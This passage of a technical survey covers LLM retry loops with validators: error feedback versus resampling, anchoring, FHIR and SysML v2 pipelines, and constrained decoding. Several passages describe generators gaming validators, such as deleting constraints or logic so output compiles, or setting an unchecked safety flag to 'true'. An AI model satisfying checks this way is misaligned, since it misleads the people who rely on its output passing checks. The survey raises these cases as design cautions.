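E is the average over runs, and the fraction is zero in a run that accepts nothing. The inequality holds no matter when the user stops the run, up to the point where the rule has collected as many outputs as the user asked for. If the user wants one output, the left side is the chance that a run returns a wrong one.

α limits the share of all runs that return a wrong output, not the share of accepted outputs that are wrong. In the 2,000-task example, the plain loop returns a wrong output for 7% of tasks after one attempt and 30% after ten, and α would limit these percentages. A rule that accepted an output in only one run out of five could meet a 10% limit even if half of its accepted outputs were wrong. Anyone using the rule should therefore also check how often it accepts an output.

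The rule requires a validator that gives scores, and it works like a bet. It starts by assuming that the new proposal is wrong, in which case its recent scores should look like those of wrong proposals from the same round of past runs. The rule groups the new proposal with those old ones and divides a stake of 1 among all n proposals, betting most on the ones whose scores look most like those of correct proposals. The payout is n times the stake on the new proposal. If the new proposal is wrong, nothing sets it apart from the rest, and the average payout is at most 1. Statisticians call a payout with this property an *e-value*, and a large one is evidence that the proposal is correct.

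The longer a run, the more likely it is that some payout will be high by chance, so the threshold has to rise with the number of rounds. In a 50-round run with α = 0.1 and the error allowance spread evenly, a single proposal needs a payout of 50/0.1 = 500. The payout can never exceed n, which was at most 101 in one of the team's tests, so no proposal there could have reached 500. The team therefore uses a second set of labelled runs to lower the threshold as far as the guarantee allows.

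The generator may behave in any way within a run. It can oscillate, repeat itself or learn to exploit the validator's weaknesses, none of which the acceptance arithmetic or the 4/δ theorem covers. The demanding assumption is that the past runs and the new one are *exchangeable*, meaning roughly that they come from the same source and that their order carries no information. A new model, a new prompt or a different mix of tasks can break this assumption, and then the team needs new labels.

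Collecting those labels could take a lot of work, because a person would need to have compared every draft with the patient's email for a few hundred past bookings, including the drafts that the loop later replaced. A validator that returns only pass or fail also provides weak evidence. With f = 0 and m = 0.1, a pass is ten times as likely for a correct record as for a wrong one, so the payout would be only about 10.

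Hegazy and colleagues first tested the rule on artificial data in which high scores gradually shifted from correct proposals to wrong ones. With α = 0.10, the average error was 0.082. They then tested it on protein design. Two generators, RFdiffusion and Proteina, proposed protein structures around a fixed working part, and a pipeline built on the structure predictor ESMFold scored them. The best design of each round guided half of the next round's candidates. To determine which designs counted as correct, the researchers used AlphaFold 3, a structure predictor that needs more compute than the ESMFold pipeline.

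Each generator completed 300 runs of 30 rounds. The team tested the rule on one run at a time, using 199 of the others to calculate payouts and 100 to set the threshold. Raising α returned more designs and, as expected, more errors. Asking for up to ten designs instead of one returned more designs with little change in the error rate. Since AlphaFold 3 supplied the labels, the guarantee in this test covers only agreement with AlphaFold 3, and a design that passes might still fail to fold as intended in a laboratory.

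## Controlled experiments: does the error message help more than a fresh attempt?

When a validator rejects an artefact and returns the error, the generator gets both another attempt and information about the last one. Comparing the result with a single attempt doesn't separate the effect of the error message from the effect of trying again. If a generator solves 40% of tasks on the first try and 60% after one round of feedback, a second try at the original prompt, without the error message, might also have reached 60%.

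A fair test therefore compares feedback with blind resampling on an equal budget of attempts, tokens or seconds. Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023) made this point in *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* They tested GPT-4 on 300 Python problems from a collection of interview and contest questions. When a program failed its tests, GPT-4 received the error message, explained the fault briefly and wrote a new program.

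For GPT-4, the result depended on how attempts were split between first drafts and repairs. Ten first drafts with one repair each had 1.05 times the success rate of 20 independent drafts. Two first drafts with ten repairs each had 0.97 times the success rate of 22 independent drafts. More first drafts probably help because at least one is more likely to be nearly right.

Olausson and colleagues suspected that GPT-4's explanations of its errors were limiting its repairs, so they had 16 programmers explain the faults in 40 of its failed programs. With the programmers' explanations, 52.6% of GPT-4's repairs passed the tests, compared with 33.3% with its own. GPT-4's explanations were obviously inaccurate in 32 of 80 cases, and the programmers' in 7 of 80. A good enough message can therefore help a lot, but ordinary validator output is usually much less informative than a programmer's explanation.

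### Four ways to ask again

Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, separated the parts of the message. Three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, an open model for writing code, attempted 378 short Python exercises, with up to eight retries for each. The retry prompts came in four versions:

- **Blind resampling:** the original prompt and nothing else.
- **Notice:** the failed program and a statement that it was incorrect.
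- **Test output:** the failed program, the input on which it failed, the expected value and the actual one.
- **Diagnosis:** the test output and an instruction to explain the fault before rewriting the program.

The notice works like a placebo in a drug trial. It makes the model reread its program but gives no details of the fault.

| Model size (parameters) | First attempt | Blind resampling | Notice | Test output | Diagnosis |
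|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 56.6% | 74.9% | 68.8% | 68.8% | 68.8% |
| 3 billion | 59.8% | 77.8% | 70.9% | 73.5% | 74.3% |
| 7 billion | 70.9% | 82.0% | 80.2% | 81.0% | 82.8% |

For the smallest model, feedback from test output raised the share of solved exercises by 12.2 points over the first attempt, while a fresh attempt without that output raised it by 18.3 points. Feedback was therefore 6.1 points worse than resampling. The gap shrank to 4.3 points for the middle model and 1.0 for the largest, where it was not statistically significant.

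Scores were 0, 2.6 and 0.8 points higher with test output than with a bare failure notice at the three sizes, but none of these differences was statistically significant.

Blind resampling also generated the fewest tokens. The smallest model generated 63,000 tokens with blind resampling, 129,000 with test output and 345,000 with diagnosis. For the largest model, the figures were 49,000, 55,000 and 122,000. Blind resampling used fewer tokens partly because it solved exercises sooner and then stopped. These counts exclude the prompts, which are longer with feedback, so the difference in total tokens is larger.

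### Anchoring

Verma attributes the penalty to *anchoring*, a model's tendency to repeat its failed attempt almost unchanged when the prompt contains it. He scored the similarity of each program's text to the previous one's, based on their longest matching sequences, and counted pairs scoring above 0.95 as near-identical. Retries were near-identical in 33–68% of cases when the model saw its failed program, but in 2–14% under blind resampling.

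A correct repair may change a single character and so still get a high score, which makes exact repeats clearer evidence of useless copying. In *Feedback That Backfires* (2026), 31% of the failed actions by small models acting as agents were byte-for-byte identical to an action that had already failed in the same run. Telling the model not to repeat itself did not reduce the repetition.

Anchoring was about equally strong at all three sizes, but it hurt the larger model less. Verma's explanation is that a better model's failed program is a better starting point. He repeated the test with two models from another family, DeepSeek-Coder. The smaller one, with 1.3 billion parameters, solved 20.1% of the exercises at first. When shown its program and the notice, it scored 13.8 points lower than with resampling. The largest Qwen model solved 70.9% at first and scored 1.9 points lower than with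 resampling.

Some of this pattern arises because a weak model fails more exercises at first, which leaves more on which the two methods can differ. As a share of the exercises each model first failed, the loss was about 17% for the small DeepSeek model and 7% for the large Qwen model. The loss still shrinks, but less sharply than in raw points.

Longer prompts could also have distracted the models. To test this, Verma added two solved exercises to the first prompt, which made no significant difference. That suggests the harm comes from the model's own failed program rather than from extra code in general, although the test covered only first attempts.

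### Placebo messages on hard cases

A retry loop matters most on tasks the generator can't already solve. *Falsification, Not Exposure* (İşcan, 2026) therefore used 290 hard cases, each pairing a Python exercise with a small model (0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters) that had already failed it eight times. Each version of the prompt got four new attempts per case. A program had to pass both the tests used for feedback and hidden tests.

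These messages included up to six failed tests, with their inputs and expected results. The placebo kept the failed program, the layout and the number of bullet points, but replaced these test details with general programming requirements.

| Added to the original task | Cases solved, out of 290 |
|---|---|
| Nothing (blind resampling) | 26 |
| Failed program and test facts | 26 |
| An instruction to write a corrected, different solution | 23 |
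| Test facts alone | 15 |
| Failed program and placebo bullets | 11 |
| Failed program alone | 8 |

Every version with the failed program also included the instruction, which İşcan tested on its own in a later run.

Showing the failed program alone made results worse, and adding the test facts undid the harm. The facts also worked better than the placebo, so the content of the message mattered here, unlike in Verma's experiment. But the best message did only as well as sending no message. In a separate sample of 60 cases, the placebo worked better than the facts. That sample was too small to be conclusive, but it makes the facts' advantage less certain.

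Prompting with test facts but without the failed program solved 11 fewer cases than blind resampling, so anchoring on that program can't explain the difference. Perhaps small models handle any extra information about a failure badly.

Feedback did not lead to more false acceptances in this experiment. Under blind resampling, 42 cases produced a program that passed the visible tests, and 26 produced one that also passed the hidden tests. When the generator received the failed program and test facts, the numbers were 35 and 26. This is a small piece of evidence against the worry that feedback mainly teaches a generator to satisfy the visible tests. Determining whether compiler feedback keeps formal statements faithful requires a separate audit of their meaning.

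### A message that lists the alternatives

The experiment in *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop* seems to contradict this. Two models, with 14 and 8 billion parameters, played 50 small text adventure games. In each game, the model had four calls to write a plan of up to four commands that reached the goal.

In one game, the model planned to go east, open a chest and take a spork. The chest was already open, so the second command failed. The raw error message was "Command 1 is not admissible in the current game state" (counting from zero). The fuller message added the location of the error, the rejected command and up to 12 commands the game would accept at that point, including the one for taking the spork from the chest. The model used that command in its next plan and won.

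| Message after a failure | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, games won | Llama-3.1-8B, games won |
|---|---|---|
| Raw error | 14 of 50 | 8 of 50 |
| Location and rejected command | 18 of 50 | 9 of 50 |
| Location, rejected command and alternatives, in prose | 35 of 50 | 29 of 50 |
| The same, as a labelled JSON record | 36 of 50 | 29 of 50 |

Most of the 44- and 42-point gains over the raw error came from the list of alternatives. Pointing to the error without saying what would work instead barely helped.

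The choice of baseline explains some of the difference from the Python experiments. Both conditions received feedback, and neither was compared with blind resampling. In the main run the models' randomness was turned off, so resampling would have produced the same plan again. The raw error message may also have been a weak baseline, since in a subset of 15 games the models given it won no more games with eight calls than with four.

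The formula for independent attempts gives a rough estimate of how blind resampling would have done with randomness on. Across the four versions, Qwen won 18.5% of games on the first call and Llama 13.5%. If switching on randomness doesn't change the success rate of a single call, four independent attempts would win at most 56% of games for Qwen and 44% for Llama, and less if some games are harder than others. With the fullest message, the models won 72% and 58%. By this estimate, the weak baseline could account for up to 28 points of each gain, leaving at least 16 points for Qwen and 14 for Llama.

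Differences in what the error messages contain probably explain the rest of the disagreement. In the Python exercises, the prompt already describes the task, and a failed test shows only that the function returned one value where the test expected another, so the model still has to work out the cause. In the game, the message lists facts about the current state of the world, such as which commands the open chest allows, and these nearly give the model its next step. Without that list, new plans sampled from the original prompt can contain the right command only by luck.

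This also fits the experiment with human explanations, where programmers who explained what was wrong with an algorithm gave GPT-4 information that the test output lacked. Likewise, in Mondal and colleagues' router experiment, the humanizer's plain-English reports often failed where a person's specific instruction worked.

### Do the results hold for stronger models?

Larger models don't seem to be hurt by seeing their own failed attempts. *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (Arimbur, 2026) compared five attempts with feedback to five independent attempts on 164 Python exercises. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters solved fewer exercises with feedback (76.8% against 79.9%). Qwen3 with 32 billion solved 92.7% either way, and Llama 3.3 with 70 billion solved slightly more with feedback (93.3% against 90.9%).

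The advantage for the 70-billion-parameter model is only four exercises, and two other things could have caused it. The repairs used no randomness while the independent attempts did, and the model's first-attempt score varied by up to three points between sessions.

Arimbur also reports that feedback used less than half as many tokens as resampling for that model, 112,000 against 231,000. But resampling generated five programs for every exercise, even when the first was correct, while the repair loop stopped at the first success. If resampling had also stopped at the first success, it would have used roughly 80,000 tokens at most, so the saving would probably disappear.

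Gu, De and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested stronger models in *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (2026). They let Gemini 2.5 Flash write up to eight solutions to each of 167 contest-style programming problems. Fresh attempts did better than successive attempts in which the model saw its last program and the errors from the visible tests. Most of their advantage was on the hard problems.

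Adding 32,000 tokens of unrelated code left the accuracy of a single solution at about 62–63%, so long prompts were not the cause. The programs in a chain were more alike than independent ones, and the models also spent less time reasoning before answering. Anchoring also occurred in a larger model. On one problem, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the same program on its fifth, seventh and eighth attempts while receiving the same error.

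Weak validators also seem to account for some of feedback's poor results. A chain that receives errors only from visible tests has to stop when a program passes them, even if the program is wrong, whereas independent attempts provide other programs to choose from. When Gu and colleagues also fed back errors from the hidden tests, the chain caught up with fresh attempts for Gemini 2.5 Flash, though developers rarely have such complete tests.

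Feedback did better on formal proofs. *Fix, Not Just Resample* (Deng, Farber and colleagues, 2026) tested a proof search in which a small model proposed steps and a second model repaired those rejected by the proof checker Lean, using Lean's error message. With eight proposals per position and a limit of ten minutes per theorem, one repair per step raised the share of theorems proved by 2.8 percentage points. The time limit was the same without repair, so extra computing time doesn't explain the gain. However, the repair model was larger and specially trained for the task, and it wasn't tested without the error message, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the message.

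*Benchmarking Large Language Models for ABAP Code Generation* (2026) provides the best evidence that feedback helps a more recent model. ABAP is the programming language of SAP's business software. GPT-5 solved 19.3% of the tasks at first and 77.1% after five rounds of feedback. Six independent attempts would have solved at most 72%, according to the formula used for the text games, so feedback contributed at least 5 points and probably much more.

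The evidence on repairing real software is still inconclusive. *What Does a Repair Agent Gain from Remembering Its Failure?* (2026) tested agents on bugs from real Python projects. The stronger of two models failed 85 of 450 first attempts. On those failures, the success rate was 10.6 percentage points higher for retries that included the transcript of the failed attempt than for plain retries, but the margin of error was about 19 points.

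The penalty in models of 1 to 3 billion parameters should therefore not be treated as a general argument against error feedback. Two other findings apply more widely: strong models also get stuck on failed attempts, and a message that only describes a symptom may help no more than a fresh attempt. The strongest models in these equal-budget comparisons date from 2025, and much stronger ones have appeared since. The newer models may use error messages better, but they also need fewer repairs and do better on fresh attempts, so it's hard to predict which method gains more.

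### Writing the error message

A validator that knows the allowed values should list them. If the clinic's booking software rejects `Dr Oshay` because nobody by that name works there, its error message can list the clinicians who do. The generator can then compare the list with the email and find `Dr O'Shea`. The message's format matters less, since prose and JSON did almost equally well in the text games.

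Listing valid alternatives in the error message can also cause false acceptances. Suppose someone else has already booked half past nine on Thursday, and the message lists ten o'clock and eleven o'clock as free. The generator can satisfy the validator by choosing ten, although Maria Keller never agreed to that time. This problem did not arise in the text games, because any sequence of commands that reached the goal was correct. Listing alternatives is safe when the source determines which one is right, but the loop should prompt the user when the choice is theirs.

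Advice that applies to every failure belongs in the first prompt. *Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents* (2026) tested programs that control robots. On retries, fixed advice about the task worked as well as feedback based on the actual failure, with each leading to success in about 87–88% of the scenes that had failed. Including the fixed advice from the start raised first-attempt success from 19.3% to 36.9%, although this also made the instruction longer. After six attempts, the difference from ordinary feedback was only 2.9 points and could be due to chance.

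The prompt should include little of the history of earlier attempts. In Gu and colleagues' programming test, Gemini 2.5 Flash improved over several attempts when the prompt contained only its latest program, but not when it contained all its programs so far. A short summary may be better than either. In *Reproduction Test Generation for Java SWE Issues* (2026), models wrote tests that reproduce reported bugs, and each retry included a summary of earlier changes. Without the summary, the number of successful tests fell from 100 to 88 for a Claude Sonnet model and from 99 to 90 for GPT-5.2.

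Models may fail to correct an error even when the error message is excellent. *Feedback Friction* (2025) found that models did better as feedback improved from "correct" or "incorrect" to a strong model's analysis. Most of the remaining failures occurred because the model did not incorporate the feedback, and fewer because the feedback was wrong.

### How many retries?

The first retries bring much of the gain, but the share varies:

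| Experiment | Gain reached early | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Verma, small code models | 46–53% after two retries | Eight retries |
| Arimbur, seven code models | 76–95% after two repairs | Four repairs |
| Deng and colleagues, Lean proofs | 84–96% after one repair | Three repairs |
| *Benchmarking Large Language Models for ABAP Code Generation*, GPT-5 | 58% after two rounds | Five rounds |

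These percentages aren't directly comparable, because a longer experiment leaves more room for late gains. Verma recommends stopping after about two retries, yet about half of the gain in his experiment came later. Two is a reasonable limit if attempts are expensive or false acceptances are harmful, but the limit should depend on the task. In *A Benchmark for Language Models in Real-World System Building* (2026), GPT-5 gained more from the third round of feedback than from the second. Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually edited the files only in the first round and just rechecked them afterwards, so further rounds helped it less.

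The kind of error helps predict whether a repair will work. In Arimbur's experiment, the models eventually repaired about 77% of programs that used an undefined name and 66% of those with a syntax error, but only about 45% of those that ran and gave a wrong result. Deng and colleagues found a similar difference in proofs. One repair attempt fixed 14.6% of steps that had made no progress but only 1.8% of those with a type mismatch, which usually calls for a different approach. A loop could therefore repair steps that made no progress and start again after a type mismatch.

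Starting again also makes sense after one or two failed repairs. GPT-4 did best with many first drafts and one repair each. *ReAPO* (2026), which trains models to make better use of retries, found something similar on contest mathematics with a 1.7-billion-parameter model. Fresh attempts were slightly better when the model could generate very few answers. When it could generate many, pairing each attempt with one retry after feedback matched the success rate of 2,048 fresh attempts with about 1.7 times fewer answers.

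So a loop with six attempts could make three fresh drafts and repair each once, instead of repairing the first draft five times. It should also abandon a draft early if the generator returns it unchanged. The fresh drafts must be generated with some randomness, or they will all be the same.

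## Pipeline measurements: how many errors the loop repairs in different artefacts

Most studies of these loops use a simpler design than the controlled experiments. They count how many artefacts a validator accepts before and after the loop runs. The difference shows what a team would gain by using the loop, but it doesn't separate the effect of the error messages from the effect of extra attempts.

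The largest gain that reached full validity was in systems engineering. SysML v2 is a language for describing a machine as text, for example a vehicle whose engine has a port that connects to its transmission. *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (LaVoie, Andujar Lugo and colleagues, 2026) tested four language models on translating 151 English descriptions into SysML v2. Each draft went to SysIDE, an industrial checker, and back to the model until SysIDE reported no errors. *Closed-Loop Validation-Repair for Healthcare Interoperability* (Shen, 2026) used a similar loop on health records, with small open models writing diagnosis codes, procedure codes and doses for 320 invented cases.

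An optimisation model states a decision problem, such as which foods to buy at the lowest cost, in a form a numerical solver can use. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SemOPT*, measured what share of programs encoding such models run. Ishimizu, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Syntax Error Repair for Discrete Controller Synthesis using Large Language Model*, studied controller synthesis, in which an engineer describes a system's surroundings and requirements and a tool derives a controller that meets the requirements. They planted mistakes in working descriptions, using the kinds that experts had reported and students had made in a workshop. Baber, Hili and colleagues (2026), in *From Text to DSL*, tested a *domain-specific language*, a small language built for a single purpose, in this case describing the data behind a website.

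| Artefact | Generator | Validator | Cases | Limit on repairs | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SysML v2 models (LaVoie and colleagues) | Codex 5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek Reasoner, Mistral Large | SysIDE | 604 | Until accepted (7 at most) | 51.2% valid | 100% valid |
| Health records (Shen) | Three open models, 7–9 billion parameters | Shen's own schema | 960 | 3 | 89.0% valid | 99.0% valid |
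| Optimisation programs (Zhou and colleagues) | GPT-4.1 Nano | Running the program | Candidates for three problem sets | 3 | 53.2–66.9% run | 88.1–91.5% run |
| Controller descriptions (Ishimizu and colleagues) | GPT-4.1 | The compiler of the tool MTSA | 71 planted errors in 8 files | 4 | None valid | 85% of spelling and 64% of grammar errors fixed |
| Website data models (Baber and colleagues) | 39 open models, 0.5–32 billion parameters | A parser with some checks on references | 39 generators | N, with no value given | Not reported | 26 generators produced a valid artefact |

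The rows can't be used to rank the artefacts by difficulty, because the studies used different checks and counting rules. Shen's validator checks a short list of fields, while SysIDE checks names and types across a whole model. Baber and colleagues counted generators that produced at least one valid result, rather than individual artefacts. They also reduced the randomness after the first failure, which may have helped by itself.

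### Two thirds of the failures per round

LaVoie and colleagues recorded every round, so their data can be used to estimate what blind resampling would have achieved. The last column below gives this estimate, calculated by applying the formula for independent attempts to each model's first-draft rate and averaging the results. As with the text games, the estimate is an upper limit.

| Repairs | Accepted with error feedback | Most that fresh drafts could reach |
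|---|---|---|
| 0 | 51% | 51% |
| 1 | 84% | 73% |
| 2 | 94% | 84% |
| 3 | 98% | 91% |
| 4 | 99.7% | 94% |

After one repair, the loop was at least 11 points ahead of resampling. The error messages therefore probably made a real difference here, unlike in Verma's Python exercises. One likely reason is that SysML v2 is a rare language. A bug in a Python program is often a slip that does not recur in the next draft. In a rare language, the model tends to make the same mistake in every draft, and the error message may be the only part of the prompt that shows it is a mistake.

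A year earlier, in *SysTemp*, Bouamra, Poisson and colleagues (2025) found fewer than 150 public examples of SysML v2. The existing parser did not describe the errors it found, so they added a component that did. They ran their loop with GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on five descriptions of bicycles and bicycle parts. After five steps, only one of the five outputs was free of syntax errors. That rose to four when a template program first supplied a correct skeleton for the model to fill in. Five cases are very few, but the skeleton takes little effort to add, and with it the model no longer has to generate the syntax that never changes.

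In the SysML v2 study, the first three rounds of repair fixed 68%, 64% and 68% of the remaining failures. The repair rate hardly fell, although in theory it should drop with each round because easy cases leave the loop first. There was therefore no sign of a group of descriptions that the loop could not handle. LaVoie and colleagues calculate with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.5% of similar cases would remain invalid, but this holds only for the same mix of models, checker and style of description.

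Claude Sonnet 4.6's first drafts passed validation 83% of the time, while those of the other three language models passed between 39% and 42% of the time. All four eventually reached 100%, so the weaker generators needed more rounds but ended with equally valid output. The study did not check the accepted models against the descriptions, so it is unknown whether weaker generators also produced less faithful ones.

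### Optimisation programs that run

The figures from Zhou and colleagues show how a high repair rate can go together with a disappointing final result. Their system writes several candidate programs for each problem. When a candidate crashes or the solver reports an error, the message goes back to GPT-4.1 Nano, a small and cheap model, for up to three rounds of what they call reflection. For every 1,000 candidates, the published rates work out like this:

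| Problem set | Fail at first | Repaired | Still failing | Run in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IndustryOR | 331 | 212 (64%) | 119 | 881 |
| ComplexLP | 342 | 255 (75%) | 87 | 913 |
| ComplexOR | 468 | 383 (82%) | 85 | 915 |

ComplexOR starts with the most failures but has the highest repair rate, so it ends up level with ComplexLP. Its problems need larger programs with more indexed variables, according to Zhou and colleagues. Index mistakes are easy to make, but they are probably also easy to repair because they usually crash the program at a specific line.

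A program that runs can still solve the wrong problem. Zhou and colleagues also tested reflection without the rest of their system and compared the solver's results with the known answers. On IndustryOR, the share of correct answers rose from 47.6% to 54.8%. It fell from 41.4% to 39.6% on ComplexLP and from 44.4% to 38.9% on ComplexOR, though these two falls may be due to chance. On four easier problem sets, it changed by 0.6 points or less. Although the loop repaired most of the crashes, it did little to increase the number of correct answers.

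One reason is that most of the wrong programs never crash, so there is no error message to send back. In an IndustryOR problem about managing stock, unmet demand could carry over to the next period. The first program ruled this out by assuming that stock never falls below zero, but it ran without an error. In a separate test on IndustryOR, three rounds of reflection corrected 66.7% of the errors that stopped a program from running or left the solver without a solution, but only 21.4% of the errors in programs that ran.

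The solver reports "no solution" when the constraints contradict each other. These cases need particular care because the quickest way to remove the error is to delete a constraint. The solver would then accept the program, but the resulting plan would ignore one of the user's requirements.

Zhou and colleagues trained a second model to find faults in programs that run. It scores how well a program fits the problem description, which makes it closer to an LLM judge than to a validator. A low score starts a search through other formulations of the problem. With this addition, accuracy on the three hard sets reached 64.3%, 82.9% and 66.7%. The system still got 40 problems wrong. The mathematics was wrong in 28 of them, most often a constraint, and the whole approach was wrong in nine. Only three had a fault in the code, so more rounds of code repair would help very little.

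### Which errors go and which stay

Errors are easiest to repair when the model has the right content in the wrong notation. Of the 106 failing records in Shen's loop, 102 had a value in the wrong format or outside a list of allowed values. For example, a model wrote `BD` for "twice a day", an abbreviation in international use, where the schema required the American `BID`. Another wrote the procedure code `74140` as `CPT_74140`. The first repair attempt fixed 77 of the 106 records, the second fixed 19, and the third fixed none.

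Each repair prompt included the name of the faulty field and the rule it had broken. When the rule was a list of allowed values, the prompt therefore included the permitted answers. This kind of message worked best in the text games. Shen also ran the models with randomness turned off, so the new prompt must have caused the improvement, although a bare notice of failure might have produced part of it.

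Missing punctuation and unsupported symbols are good candidates for repair. Baber and colleagues report missing semicolons as a typical fault in first drafts, and a parser can locate these exactly. Undeclared names are also good candidates, as in Arimbur's Python experiment, because the error message contains the name.

Errors are harder to repair when they are close together. GPT-4.1 often fixed a missing comma in a controller description when the surrounding code was correct, but it consistently failed when Ishimizu and colleagues removed commas from several lines in a row. A compiler reports the place where it can no longer parse the text, which may be some distance from the first error when there are several in a row. According to the study, the messages from MTSA, the synthesis tool, are often misleading even for a single error.

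Further attempts to fix a persistent error sometimes made the file worse. GPT-4.1 rewrote the correct `Team(ID=0)` as `Team[ID=0]`, which the compiler rejects. Ishimizu and colleagues also warn that a model can make a file compile by deleting the whole block of logic that contains the error. They count a file as repaired when it compiles, so their success rates may be too high.

LaVoie and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between the number of repairs a SysML v2 model needed and either its length or the benchmark's difficulty ratings. When an error remained after a round, it was usually because the generator had left the flagged lines unchanged. This is another case of anchoring, this time in large commercial models. In this study it only added extra rounds, and a program can detect it by comparing just the flagged lines before and after each repair.

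Rare languages remain a problem because models are trained on few examples of them and the tools are less mature. Background knowledge in the prompt helps somewhat. When Ishimizu and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 the grammar rules, a complete example and a set of typical mistakes with corrections, the share of grammar errors it fixed rose from 57% to 64%. Precision, roughly the share of edits that were right, rose more, from 52% to 82%. The added material mainly kept the model from damaging correct lines.

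Even at these rates, the loop can save a lot of labour. GPT-4.1 took an average of 77 seconds per file, compared with 268 seconds for five people, most of them graduate students who worked with such models. This comparison somewhat overstates the model's advantage, because its average includes files where errors remained. The people could also run out of time, as they had a limit of ten minutes per file.

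### Health records and the FHIR validator

Hospitals exchange records in FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), a standard format from the organisation HL7. A FHIR record is a nested structure, often in JSON, with fixed types, required fields and links to other records. FHIR's own validation operation, `$validate`, can check a record against the general structure, a stricter *profile* that a country or hospital has defined, and official lists of clinical codes.

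Shen's schema borrows fields from FHIR but checks much less. For example, it checks that a procedure code has five digits but not that the code exists, so a person has to notice and replace any invented five-digit code.

Shen's schema also shows how a validator can push a generator towards a wrong record. The schema allows five dosage units: `mg`, `ml`, `g`, `mcg` and `units`. One of the ten records that the loop failed to repair gave a dose in `mg/kg/hour`, a rate that depends on the patient's weight and that none of these units can express. If the rate was clinically right, this was a false rejection, and the record could have passed only with a different dose. It was better for the record to fail and go to a person.

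The other rule concerns two safety flags, which show whether someone has checked for allergies and drug interactions. The schema accepts only `true`. A model that writes `false` gets an error message, and the obvious repair is to write `true`, even if nobody has checked anything. A safer design would accept both values and send every record with a `false` flag to a clinician.

Some newer pipelines use the official validator. *Infherno* (2025) puts a validation loop around an agent that turns clinical notes into FHIR records. *Schema-Grounded LLM Extraction for FHIR Patient Digital Twins* (2026) runs the HL7 validator on each record and starts a repair only for messages marked "error" or "fatal". It only logs warnings.

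This filter is sensible because the official validator has a reputation for false alarms. *BabelFSH* describes a toolkit for publishing medical code lists in FHIR and reports that many of the HL7 validator's messages are false positives. The toolkit therefore makes the validator optional and ignores its errors when deciding whether to continue. A developer can ignore a false positive, but a retry loop would reject correct output because of it.

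Passing the full check is still weak evidence that the content is correct. Kirchsteiger, Heiler and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Medication Leaflets Utilizing FHIR and an LLM-Based Question-Answer Pipeline*, had GPT-4o extract 36 fields from each of ten Austrian medication leaflets. A program put the answers into FHIR templates, and only records that passed `$validate` could enter the database. The fields with a prescribed format had no format errors, but accuracy was only 0.20 out of 1 for precautions and 0.30 for drug interactions. Most of these errors came from splitting up or misplacing information that belonged together.

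Before validation, their program also left out optional fields with no value and wrote "not applicable" in any other empty field. This prevents a structural error, but if GPT-4o overlooks a passage of the leaflet, the patient may read a false statement that the topic doesn't apply.

The content of FHIR records was difficult for models of that generation in any case. Idrissi-Yaghir, Arzideh and colleagues (2025), in *Using a Diverse Test Suite to Assess Large Language Models*, asked models to rebuild FHIR records from 150 synthetic patient notes, without a repair loop. The best model, GPT-4.5-preview, scored 0.36 out of 1 for agreement with the original records. A program corrected common formatting errors first, so those errors do not explain the low score. Part of the gap may come from the notes, because GPT-4o had written them from the records and could have left out details that no model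 could then recover.

### Blocking errors during generation

A retry loop corrects an invalid artefact after the model has written it. Constrained decoding prevents the model from writing one. A language model produces text one token at a time, and at each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. Normally the software picks the next token from this whole list. Constrained decoding adds a program that follows the grammar or schema alongside:

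1. The program looks at the text so far and works out which tokens could come next in a valid artefact.
2. It sets the probability of every other token to zero.
3. It scales the remaining probabilities up so that they add up to 1 again, and the software picks a token from these.
4. It updates its position in the grammar and returns to step 1. The token that ends the output stays blocked until the artefact is complete.

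In Maria Keller's appointment record, the model could not write "half an hour" after `"duration_minutes":`, because only a number may follow, and it could not put an explanation before the opening bracket. It also could not write the closing bracket until the record had a `start` field, so it could not omit that field, an error the loop needed a second attempt to fix.

Constrained decoding would also have prevented the wrong formats and unlisted values that made up 102 of Shen's 106 failures. *Schema Enforcement and Structured-Output Stability in Locally Deployed LLMs* supports this with a direct comparison on clinical admission notes. Three open models processed 70 notes in each of three runs. One set-up asked for JSON in the prompt and allowed one retry, while the other enforced the schema.

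| Model | Valid at first, prompt only | Still invalid after one retry | Valid at first, schema enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 52–55 of 70 | 13–15 of 70 | 70 of 70 |
| Llama3-Med42-8B | 67–68 of 70 | 0–2 of 70 | 70 of 70 |
| Meta-Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 68–69 of 70 | 0 of 70 | 70 of 70 |

The retry was nearly enough for the two Llama models, but it fixed only two to four notes per run for Mistral. More retries might have fixed others. Enforcing the schema got the same result without retries.

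A grammar cannot express every rule that a validator checks. A standard grammar can require a name at a certain point in a SysML v2 model, but it cannot check that the model has declared that name. A more elaborate program could keep a list of declared names, but this would not be enough if the language allows an artefact to mention a part before declaring it. The program would have to accept the name without being able to check that a declaration follows.

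Of the 604 first drafts in LaVoie and colleagues' study, 369 followed the grammar, but SysIDE rejected 60 of those for other reasons, such as references to missing parts and mismatched types. If constrained decoding had forced the other 235 drafts into correct grammar and SysIDE had accepted them at the same rate, about 84% of all drafts would have passed at the first attempt, which is what one round of error feedback achieved. The true figure would probably be lower, since a model that gets the grammar wrong is likely to make other mistakes too.

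Constrained decoding can also change the answer, because the program blocks tokens one at a time without accounting for what would come next. When the model tries to give the dose in `mg/kg/hour`, it starts with `mg`, which Shen's schema allows. The program then blocks `/kg`, so the model has to close the value, and the record gives the dose in `mg`. A retry loop would have rejected the original unit and, after three failed repairs, passed the record to a person, but with constrained decoding nothing is rejected, so no one reviews the record.

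In Ray's test with meeting requests, constrained decoding produced about six times as many wrong calendar entries as unconstrained decoding. The test used one small model whose entries were all valid without constraints, so the constraints had no benefit to offset the harm. Mistral's case is different because about a quarter of its first drafts were invalid.

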